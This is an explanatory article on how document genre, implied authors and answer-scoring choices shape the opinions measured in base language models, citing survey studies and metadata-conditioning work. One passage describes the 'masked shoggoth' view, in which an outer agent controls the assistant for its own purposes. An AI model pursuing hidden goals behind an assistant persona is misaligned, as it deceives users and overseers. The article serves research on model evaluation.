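# How document genre shapes the opinions measured in base language models

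## What it means to ask a base model for an opinion

A base language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this to produce text of any length. The model has not been trained to answer people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have nevertheless given these models questionnaires on topics such as guns, abortion and religion, and compared the results with human respondents' answers.

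A base model continues whatever document it is given, so a researcher who wants its opinion has to write a document in which an answer is likely to come next, such as a survey record, an exam paper, an interview transcript or a forum thread. Different people write in each of these, and they may well answer the same question differently. The "opinion" a researcher measures therefore depends on both the model and the document around the question.

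### Pretraining and post-training

The pieces of text that a model predicts are tokens: short words, or fragments of longer ones. If x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the tokens of a text, the model computes

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the probability of the token at position t given everything before it. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of such terms, one per token. During pretraining, developers run the model over a huge stock of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that really did come next receive more probability. A model that has gone through this stage and no other is a base model. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) draws the line in the same place, at next-word prediction "without further fine-tuning".

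Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, built to stand in for human preferences, scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models, as is nearly every system the public types questions into.

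Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training changes a model's output. They had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries, then checked where the base version ranked each token the chat version had produced. The chat version's token was the base version's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The differences were mostly stylistic ("However", "Thank", apologies, safety warnings) and clustered near the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches a style.

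For opinions, the inference is weaker than it looks. The base model predicted each token from the chat model's reply so far, so it was continuing text that already read like an assistant's answer. And the answer to a survey question may be a single token at the start of the reply, where the two models differ most.

### Why a bare question may get no answer

A chat assistant asked whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to a religion will reply, but a base model given the same question may continue with another question. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) explains that web pages often list a question among related questions without answering any of them. On a page of essay topics, for example, a second topic is a good prediction after the first. Lin and colleagues list other behaviors of base models, including repeating the question, adding background to it, and answering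 it in a rambling or unhelpful way.

Han also measured how much the surrounding text can fix this. The 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 produced five responses to each of 300 prompts, and GPT-4 judged them against responses from text-davinci-003, an older post-trained model from OpenAI. The base model won 11.4 percent of the comparisons when given only the prompt. When Han placed about nine example requests with replies from GPT-3.5 before the prompt, it won 78.4 percent, with no change to its weights. With examples picked at random, regardless of topic, it won 62.9 percent.

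Those scores measure helpfulness, but one of Han's test prompts, a demand for a brutal insult with swearing, comes close to a question of attitude. The base model sometimes produced a polite refusal and sometimes a stream of abuse. Han guesses that the output varied because some of the worked examples contained refusals by ChatGPT and others contained ordinary compliance. Someone who saw only the refusal might have concluded that the base model had moral objections to the request.

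A much smaller addition can be enough to get an answer. QSTN's *Guide*, a tutorial for software that runs surveys on language models, gave a tiny base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. When the prompt stopped after the options, the model continued with a remark about percentages, as if the page were explaining a table of results. When the prompt ended with an answer cue, closing words that invite an answer, the model gave one. The cue "Answer: (" produced "A", the letter for reading a book, and so did a cue written to resemble a participant's response in a transcript. This agreement is weak evidence because the test used only one question and one very small model. "A" was also the first option, and models can favour a letter regardless of the answer it stands for (label bias).

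### One question in four documents

Document genre means the kind of document a prompt appears to be. Layout, headings, tone and the way the text breaks off all contribute to it. Genre matters because the prompt makes some kinds of writer or speaker more likely than others, and the model predicts what the implied author would write next.

In July 2021 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 10,221 adults whether several developments were good or bad for society, including a "decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion". Eleven percent chose "very good", 11 percent "somewhat good", 35 percent "neither good nor bad", 24 percent "somewhat bad" and 18 percent "very bad"; 2 percent gave no answer. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) later put the same question to base models in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*.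 The question is a useful example because it has no correct answer, people's responses span the whole scale, and it is easy to think of places where nearly everyone would lean one way.

Here it is in four invented documents, in short form.

| Version | What the document contains | Where the model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Survey record | A respondent number and some earlier items with their answers, then: "A decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion: good or bad for our society?" Five lettered options, from very good to very bad. | After "Response:" |
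| Exam question | The heading "Choose the best answer", then: "A decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion is…" The same five lettered options. | After "Answer:" |
| Interview turn | A magazine interview. The reporter asks: "A decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion. Good or bad for our society?" No options. | After the guest's name and a colon |
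| Forum post | A thread with the title "A decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion: good or bad for our society?" Two users have already replied. No options. | After "Me:" |

The same twelve words name the decline in every row, but the rows differ in who would plausibly be writing, for whom, and what an answer looks like. In the survey record, the answer is one respondent's tick. The exam heading suggests that there is a correct letter in an answer key, which is odd for a question about religion and society. A reporter thought the interview guest was worth talking to, and the guest will probably give reasons. The forum user is joining an argument.

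Some real prompts fit more than one row. Moon and colleagues print the item with lettered options, add an instruction to answer with one of the letters, and end on "Answer:". This format could appear in a survey or an exam. Earlier, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) said in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they put Pew's questions to models with the standard prompts for question-answering tests, because the questions and the tests are both multiple choice.

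### What a change of genre is not

Three other changes to a prompt can move the answer, and it is easy to mistake them for an effect of genre.

Rewording changes the question. "Fewer people going to church" differs from a decline in belonging to an organized religion, and human respondents might well answer the two versions differently too.

A persona is an explicit description of the respondent. Santurkar and colleagues supplied one as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short free-text biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat. Moon and colleagues used whole life stories, written in the first person by a base model in reply to "Tell me about yourself".

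Reordering changes the sequence of the options but not their wording. Pew showed the scale in reverse order to half of its sample, and Moon and colleagues randomly reversed it for their models.

A prompt's genre, persona, wording and response format are distinct in principle, but they tend to change together in practice. A life story that follows "Tell me about yourself" describes a respondent, but it also makes the prompt read like an interview. A party affiliation given as an answered survey item makes the prompt look more like a half-completed questionnaire. The four versions above have the same problem. People on forums don't offer lettered options, so changing a survey record to a forum post changes the response format as well as the genre. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of genre have to hold the wording, persona and option order fixed, and report whatever they could not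 hold fixed.

### What researchers want to know

People measure the opinions of base models for different reasons, and the reasons do not all call for the same prompt.

Some researchers want to know what views the training text contains. Moon and colleagues describe a model's output as a "mixture of voices" from the people who wrote that text. On this view, a questionnaire samples the mixture, but any one kind of document samples it unevenly. A survey record draws on the voices found in survey records, which are a small and unusual part of the internet. Researchers with this aim would do better to use many kinds of document, especially those in which people argue about religion, and to report the spread of results.

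Others want to simulate a human population, as a cheap pilot for a survey of real people. They can check the simulation against real human answers, and the best prompt is the one that comes closest to them. Moon and colleagues measured the gap as how much of the model's answer distribution would have to shift along the scale to match the human one, so lower is better. On the Pew survey that contains the religion item, their best result with the base model Llama-3-70B was 0.313, more than three times the gap of 0.091 between two random halves of the human sample.

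Post-trained models did worse at this. On another Pew survey, about food and biomedical issues, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored between 0.227 and 0.254 depending on the persona method, and the post-trained version scored between 0.413 and 0.462, where lower is better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds the same pattern across model families and many behavioural tasks, and the gap is wider in newer models. It also finds that personas do not improve predictions of what a particular person will do. This is compatible with some success at matching whole populations, which is all Moon and colleagues attempted.

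The remaining use is as a baseline for judging how post-training changed a model. Santurkar and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 Pew questions, scoring each model's agreement with each demographic group from 0 to 1. The base model davinci agreed about equally with very conservative Americans (0.772) and very liberal ones (0.768). The post-trained text-davinci-003 agreed less with both groups, but more with very liberal Americans (0.711) than with very conservative ones (0.661). It also put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent. In a comparison like this, giving both models the same document matters more than which document the researcher picks. But a tilt measured with a multiple-choice form may not appear in a forum thread.

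Suppose a base model's responses to the forum version of the religion item were mostly "good riddance", while its responses to the survey version were close to Pew's percentages. The forum result is an error for someone simulating the American public, but it may be the most interesting result in the data for someone studying the training text. Someone who wants a baseline could use either version, or preferably both.

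### Whose opinion it is

These researchers all use "the model's opinion" as shorthand for a measured position, meaning the score or answer distribution that a questionnaire yields for a model under one stated prompt and one scoring method. Santurkar and colleagues explain in a footnote that they do not regard language models as having opinions of their own, and that they take the answers to reflect the opinions of the people involved in designing the models.

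Whether anything more lies behind a measured position is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued for what it calls the persona selection model. On this account, pretraining produces a predictor that can simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. An answer to the religion item would then come from a character, and a different document could elicit a different character. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how much it leaves out. Its post describes a range of views about post-trained models, and a questionnaire score is compatible with either extreme. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", an outer agent that controls the assistant like a puppet for its own purposes. At the other, the model is more like a neutral operating system on which the assistant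 runs, and has no views of its own.

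## How the form of a document implies an author

The usual account of why different documents can bring out different characters is that a base model infers the implied author from the text so far. It can do this even if the text doesn't name the author, just as a person can tell from one page of a letter whether a lawyer or a jilted boyfriend wrote it.

Pretraining favours models that pick up such clues. For each token, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a yes-or-no question appears equally often in survey records, where 54 percent of the answers are "yes", and in forum threads, where 67 percent are. A model that ignored the difference would do best to give "yes" a probability of 0.605 everywhere. A model that gave 0.54 in the survey records and 0.67 in the threads would have a lower average penalty.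 A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 1 would do worse than either, because its penalty would be infinite whenever the answer was "no". So training pushes a model towards the proportions found in each kind of document.

### The author mix

In symbols, the account looks like this:

P(answer | question, genre) = Σ_z P(z | question, genre) × P(answer | question, genre, z)

The vertical bar means "given", and z stands for a kind of author. The left side is the probability of an answer when a particular question appears in a particular genre of document, which is what a questionnaire measures. The first factor on the right is how likely each kind of author is, given that document, and these probabilities together make up the author mix. The second factor is how likely that kind of author is to give the answer in that setting. Multiplying the two factors for each kind of author and adding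 the results gives the measured probability.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, has nearly the same formula, and uses it to make precise the "mixture of voices" that Moon and colleagues wrote about:

p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

Here u is the next thing a person writes, c is everything before it, and z covers the writer's identity, beliefs, desires and intentions. The integral replaces the sum because people vary continuously. The only substantive difference is that Kang treats the context as a single variable, while the formula above splits it into question and genre so that one can change while the other stays fixed.

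The formula is mathematically true for any probabilities and any way of sorting authors, so no experiment could refute it. Kang's claim about models is empirical and could be wrong. Kang argues that pretraining pulls a model's predictions towards the distribution of its training text, and that with enough representative data the two would nearly coincide. Since a vast number of people wrote that text, the model ends up approximating a mixture of them. Kang claims only that the network comes to behave "as if" it tracked the state of the speaker, not that it calculates an author mix internally.

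Base models do predict human writing well, and better than post-trained ones. Kang compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on several collections of conversations. On comments from Reddit, the base version of Qwen3-14B was about as uncertain over each token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. For the post-trained version the figure was 86, although Kang also gave that version an instruction to simulate a user, so the prompts were not identical. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, took human-written openings from five genres, including news articles, fiction and opinion pieces, and had both kinds of model continue them. The detector Pangram flagged 9.2 percent of the base models' continuations as AI-written and 98.5 percent of the post-trained models'. (Anand and colleagues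 had first screened the base models' output for breakdowns such as repetition.)

These results concern style and word choice. A model could imitate a forum post perfectly and still be wrong about how many forum users hold a given view.

### The same question with two sets of authors

This example illustrates the formula with invented numbers. Suppose the religion item is a yes-or-no question about whether it is good for society that fewer people belong to an organized religion, and there are only three kinds of author. Ordinary respondents say yes with probability 0.55, supporters of the decline with probability 0.90, and opponents with probability 0.10.

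In a survey record, let the author mix be 0.8 ordinary respondents, 0.1 supporters and 0.1 opponents. The probability of a yes is

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.54.

In a forum thread, let it be 0.2 ordinary respondents, 0.6 supporters and 0.2 opponents:

0.2 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.67.

The score has risen by 13 points and nobody has changed their mind. Different people turned up.

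The forum's mix of opinions can differ from the survey's because a pollster chooses whom to ask, while forum users decide for themselves whether to post. Suppose the survey's mix matches the whole population, and that supporters are 24 times as likely as ordinary people to post in such a thread, and opponents eight times as likely. Ordinary people, supporters and opponents then post in the ratio 0.8 to 2.4 to 0.8, which is exactly the forum mix. Multipliers this large seem plausible because most people never post about religion, and a few enthusiasts can fill a thread.

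Genre can also change what the same person would say. An ordinary respondent who ticks a box in private may go along with the others in a thread full of supporters. If that raises their chance of saying yes from 0.55 to 0.75, the forum score rises by another 4 points, to 0.71, because ordinary respondents make up only a fifth of the forum mix. In the survey record, where they make up four fifths, the same change would have added 16 points.

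| Document | Ordinary / supporters / opponents | Ordinary respondent says yes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Forum, different people | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Forum, different people, and ordinary ones follow the crowd | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Forum, same people as the survey, and ordinary ones follow the crowd | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

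The last row is hard to interpret because a score of 0.67 can come from a change in who is answering or from the same people answering differently. The distinction matters a good deal for simulating the American public. A changed mix of authors means that the model is sampling the wrong people, whereas a changed answer from the same person may be realistic, since people do answer interviewers and paper forms differently. Fixing the author with a persona and then varying the genre would help to separate the two explanations, provided the persona doesn't change the genre.

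### From an imaginary encyclopedia to simulators

The idea that language models infer authors is older than Kang's formula. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated it with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten things that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles without bylines, split equally among the three types of author, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

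The network's own articles had about the same mix as the encyclopedia's, with 31 percent consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and 36 percent only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Andreas then started the network in the average state it had been in during A articles. It produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time and otherwise wrote like an author who believed everything.

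The network as a whole has no coherent view of its world, since it will assert a proposition in one article and contradict it in the next, but each article is mostly consistent because it imitates one author. Andreas extends this point to real models in a footnote, saying that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief on any given proposition. Andreas claims only that real language models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations of what a writer believes and wants, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

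One earlier experiment that Andreas reviews comes close to measuring an attitude. In 2017 researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Forcing the unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

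Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. GPT-3, a base model, answered about 38 percent truthfully after an ordinary list of questions and answers. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The examples in the prompts were unrelated to the test questions, so they gave away no answers, but they did imply who was answering. The experiment tests cues about authors in general, and only partly genre, because Professor Smith is a persona and the truthful prompt also stated the professor's aim outright.

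The implied author can emerge partway through the writing. Andreas imagines a model that is partway through a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property, and happens to pick "sentient" as the next word. It then has to predict the other beliefs of someone who thinks root vegetables are sentient.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the same point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues use ChatGPT, which is post-trained, as their example, but their argument is about base models. They describe a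 model as holding many possible characters at once and narrowing the range as the text goes on.

Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, terms they take from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern how any starting situation develops without favoring an outcome. On this view, the simulator has no wants of its own, though a character it simulates can. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice" that the right prompt could bring out. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's account of assistants as characters, takes a related view.

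If a model is asked fifty questions in one document, its answers therefore tend towards those of a single respondent, whereas asking them in fifty separate documents draws a new respondent each time. In the invented forum, once the writer has answered yes to one question, the share of supporters in the author mix rises from 0.60 to 0.81, and the share of opponents falls from 0.20 to 0.03. The probability of a yes to a second, similar question rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

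### Documents that nobody in particular wrote

Talk of authors and characters fits a forum post better than a server log. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) make this objection to the role-play picture in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. An automatic process writes a log file, and thousands of people may have contributed to a piece of software. Both texts have a perspective, in their sense of the word, but neither offers a character to play. Their experiments, mainly on the post-trained GPT-3.5, found that such formats shifted the values it expressed. Andreas similarly concedes that real training text includes output from automated processes that nobody could sensibly call intentional.

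The problem affects the documents that opinion researchers use most. In a survey record, a pollster writes the question, a respondent picks the answer, and software may add the line that joins them. An exam's answer key gives the official answers of whoever set the exam. If a committee set it, those answers may not match what any member would say in private. Even in an ordinary article, parts such as the date and the copyright notice depend on the publisher's habits and very little on the writer's beliefs.

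The formula still works if z stands for a kind of source, which may be a person, a committee or a machine. But the account becomes less useful for prediction as z gets broader. Most people could guess what a churchgoer or a militant atheist would say about the decline of organized religion. They would have no basis for guessing what opinion would appear in a log file, so the account gives little idea of how a model would answer the question in one.

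### Labelling the source

A web page's address identifies its source, but developers usually discard it before pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo that adds the site's name to the start of each document for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent uses documents without these names, so that the finished model also works without them. All the models in this line of work are small base models.

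On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the addresses matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Random strings worked just as well as the addresses, as long as every page from a site had the same string. The useful information in training therefore seems to be which documents share a source, roughly as the author account would predict.

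The addresses also changed the finished model's behavior. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent without an address, 53.6 percent after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 percent after a trivia site's address. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's open-ended text less toxic. It had a similar but smaller effect on an ordinary model that had never seen a labelled document, presumably because web text mentions addresses often enough for a model to learn from them. Gao and colleagues also invented addresses to suit the subject of each of the ten tests. These raised the MeCo model's average score by 0.5 points, but the ordinary model's by only 0.1.

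It is uncertain how far this generalises. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages and could not reproduce MeCo's gains. Their own version, which mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, beat ordinary training by an average test score of 47.8 to 46.7 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 46.9 to 46.7 without them. They also tried labelling each page's topic and format, which is the closest any study discussed here comes to labelling genre. These labels did not speed up training, but they could be used to steer the model afterwards. Supplying a suitable label raised the average on the same tests from 46.7 to 47.5.

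Training with labels can make a model worse at completing short, unlabeled texts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages so that they knew the true source of every text. They made 32 grammars by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Some models saw labels for the rules in half of their training texts, and others never saw any. No model saw labels during testing. Given the first five tokens of a text, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two models succeeded 82 and 83 percent of the time.

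Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a formula like the one for the author mix, but with grammars in place of authors. A model that is often given the label learns well what each grammar produces, but gets less practice at identifying the grammar without it. They examined the models' internal states after five tokens and found that models trained with detailed labels could identify the grammar no better than chance.

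None of this work measured opinions. Gao and colleagues come closest by measuring toxicity, but a model can be toxic on either side of a question. Their results do show that a base model can use a cue about source, and that the cue changes the content of its answers as well as their tone. They don't show how much an answer on abortion or religion would change. The failure on short prompts came from training with labels, so it isn't a finding about ordinary base models. But survey prompts are typically short, so anyone using a base model trained on labelled documents should check whether a single question on its own gives the model enough context.

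An anecdote about one prompt suggests that large models can recognise a source from very little information. In a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus reports that gpt-4-base, the base version of GPT-4, gave substantial probability only to commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, though the prompt never mentioned the site.

### What would count against the account

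Some mix of the three kinds of author above will produce any score from 0.10 to 0.90, so this account can explain any result in that range if researchers choose the mix after seeing the score. Measuring the mix separately avoids this problem.

A researcher could add a line to the forum post, just before the answer, in which the writer says where they stand on religion, and have the model fill it in a few hundred times. The replies give an estimate of the author mix, and the answers that follow each kind of reply show what each kind of author says. The average of those answers, weighted by how common each kind of author is, should be close to the original post's score. If, for example, the average is 0.67 and the original score is 0.54, either the model is not behaving like a mixture of those authors or the extra line has changed the document more than it seemed to. Trying several versions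 of the line would help to tell which.

Consistency is another test. If a document leads the model to write as one kind of author, its answers to related questions should agree more within that document than across separate ones, as in the rise from 0.67 to 0.82. The researcher would have to shuffle the options to rule out label bias. The order of the options is also almost no evidence of who is answering, so if reversing it changes the score as much as switching from a survey to a forum does, the mix of authors can't be the main cause of the score.

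The most serious rival explanation is that certain words make other words more likely. Forum threads about religion contain a lot of "good riddance", survey records contain a lot of "neither good nor bad", and a model could learn both patterns without representing an author. Andreas allows that someone may build a purely syntactic model that explains some of the same predictions. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models infer from context whether a text comes from a truthful group of writers, but leaves open whether they detect truth or only the surface features of truthful text.

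The evidence so far doesn't separate the two explanations cleanly. In the imaginary encyclopedia they are the same, because an A author is only a pattern of which statements occur together. The unit in the review network might track the reviewer's attitude or the density of words like "great". The model can't have memorised what follows MeCo's invented addresses, because the sites don't exist, but the addresses contained words such as "fact" and "quiz", which might explain the effect. The TruthfulQA prompts are harder to explain by shared vocabulary, because their examples were unrelated to the test questions and the professor still made a difference of 20 points.

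In one sense the dispute is about degree, because a base model learns only from which tokens follow which, so any notion it has of an author must also come from word statistics. In practice, the vocabulary and author explanations differ in how far a cue can influence answers beyond its own topic. Suppose there are two threads about timetables, one from a board for religious parents who homeschool and one from a board for amateur astronomers, with every mention of God and the stars removed. Someone in each thread then asks whether the decline of organized religion is good for society. If the model's answers still differ, overlap in vocabulary is a poor explanation, and an inference about who is posting is a much better one.

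## How an answer is read from the model's continuation

Testing either explanation requires turning the model's continuation into a score. When a question has lettered options, researchers often end the prompt at the answer cue and calculate the score from the probability of each letter as the next token, without having the model write an answer. This calculation involves several choices, and a careless one can produce an apparent opinion from almost no evidence.

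### From the answer cue to a distribution

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, follow a procedure that Santurkar and colleagues introduced and many others have copied. The prompt starts with the word "Question:", followed by the question, one lettered option per line, and "Answer:". The researchers keep only the model's next-token probabilities for the option letters.

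These rarely add up to 1, because a line break, the word "The" and thousands of other tokens could also come next. The researchers therefore renormalize, which means dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the valid letters. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gives the formula:

P̂(o) = P(o | prompt) / Σ_ω P(ω | prompt)

Here o is one option, and ω runs over all the valid options. If A, B and C are the valid options and have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, their normalized probabilities are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

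Small variations in this step can change the result. A letter with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the same letter without one, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, add the two tokens' probabilities together. Some researchers raise e to the power of each probability before dividing by the total. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* warns against this because it nearly removes the differences between small probabilities. For example, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 should become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but with the extra step they become 0.334, 0.333 and 0.333, which hides a clear preference for the first answer.

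Commercial providers may also reveal only the most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps any valid letters among the top 20 tokens and estimates the missing ones from the leftover probability. If it finds none, it records an even split across the options. An even split in the results may therefore mean that the model gave the options equal probability or that it was not answering the question.

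### When almost no probability is on an answer

Renormalizing the probabilities of the answer options discards their total, the only number that shows whether the model was likely to answer the question. Here are two invented prompts for the religion item, with three options.

| Where the prompt ends | Good | Neither | Bad | Anything else | After renormalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "Response:" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.17 |
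| After the list of options | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.17 |

The final column is the same in both rows, but in the second row the model would have written something other than an answer 99.4 percent of the time. Even the remaining 0.6 percent may not all be answers. If "good" is option A, some of its 0.003 may come from sentences that begin with the word "A", such as "A total of 10,221 adults took part."

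Base models sometimes put very little total probability on the valid answer letters. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew single tokens from each model in batches of 100 until they had 50 valid letters, discarding the rest, which has the same effect as renormalizing. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 needed an average of about 70 batches per question, so roughly 0.7 percent of its tokens were valid. The 70-billion-parameter base version needed about 22 batches, or 2 percent, and its chat version needed only two. These percentages are rough, since a few questions that need many batches can dominate an average. The prompt explicitly asked for a letter and ended with "Answer:", so an answer cue doesn't guarantee that a model will usually produce a valid letter.

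Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on sentences about drawing a red or blue marble from a bag and found a milder version of the problem. Eight base models put between 0.30 and 0.54 of their probability on the colours in the bag, while their post-trained versions put between 0.54 and 1.00 on them. They consider a total of 0.30 too low to interpret, and examine how a model divides its probability between the colours only when the total is above about 0.75.

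An experiment with deliberately damaged models supports this caution. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave four-option knowledge questions to the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B, which put 78.7 percent of its probability on the four letters. After they added random noise to its weights, one copy put only 4.5 percent there. That copy still gave one letter the highest probability on every question, but it was right 25.7 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. A high total doesn't prove much either, since a less noisy copy put 93.5 percent on the letters but was right only 39 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the undamaged model.

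### Averaging over the order of the options

Label bias is the next problem. Suppose the religion item has two options. When "good" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.70, and when "bad" is option A, it gives A 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for "good". The average for "good" is 0.55, so someone who had tried only the first order would have reported a much stronger opinion. The average for the letter A is 0.65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure the excess over an even split and call it A-bias:

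A-bias = P("A", averaged over orders) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Here it is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, three times the model's lean towards "good".

Averaging a model's answer probabilities over different orders of the options can reveal a preference hidden by a stronger bias toward one label. Khan and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-0.6B, with its weights quantized to four bits, what would be most useful at home in a power failure. The model chose whatever was in slot A under all four orders they tested. But when they averaged over those orders, its probability was highest for flashlights and batteries, at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up.

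If the model completely ignores the content of the options, averaging over the different option orders gives an even split. After averaging, a model that always picks A therefore looks as undecided as one that gives every option equal probability under every order. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at each order separately.

Shuffling the options of an opinion scale can make the document less like a survey, because most of the 120 possible orders of five options put answers such as "somewhat bad" out of sequence. Reversing the scale avoids this, but the middle option is C in both directions, so a preference for C doesn't cancel. Reversal does still expose large errors. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options changed a small post-trained model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the model leaning towards later options.

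Bhatt and Ivanova correct label bias without reordering anything. They average each label's log-probability over about 100 practice questions, then subtract that average from the label's log-probability on the real questions. Each label must be the right answer to equally many practice questions, which is hard to arrange when the questions have no right answer. A correction calculated with one prompt format worked with another in only 65 of 624 attempts. Label bias therefore depends on the prompt, so anyone comparing a survey record with an exam has to measure it separately in each.

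### Putting the answers on a scale

The last step turns the distribution into a single number. On the five-point religion item, "very good" might count as 1, "somewhat good" as 0.75, and so on down to 0 for "very bad". The score is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. Pew's human respondents score 0.43 on this scale, excluding those who gave no answer.

A score of 0.50 could come from people who all chose "neither good nor bad", from a country split evenly between the two extremes, or from a model that gave each option a fifth of its probability. A different document could shift the answers from the middle option to the two extremes without changing the score, so the whole distribution is worth keeping.

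### Reading free text

Forum posts and magazine interviews have no answer letters whose probabilities can be compared. The usual alternative is to sample many continuations and have a person or another model classify the stance of each. Suppose that out of 200 continuations of the forum post, 90 are positive about the decline of organized religion, 40 are negative, 30 are neutral and 40 drift into the history of Methodism without giving an answer. The share in favour is 45 percent of all the continuations, or 56 percent of those that gave an answer. Leaving out the 40 off-topic continuations is a form of renormalizing, so the results should include their number. With 160 usable answers, the 56 percent also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

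Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 10 post-trained models and 32 million simulated responses about politics. They reversed the options or replaced the letters with full text, and measured how well each model's answers agreed on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the larger models, agreement was 0.27 when they took the answer from the first token's probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. They advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) repeat this advice in *QSTN*, their paper on the survey software of that name.

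Neither paper tested base models. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the methods that limit a model to valid options do well because they resemble instruction-tuning exercises, which base models have not been trained on. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the most likely first letter often differs from the answer a model goes on to write, and that this mismatch grows as models get worse at following instructions, so first letters are probably a poor measure of a base model's answers.

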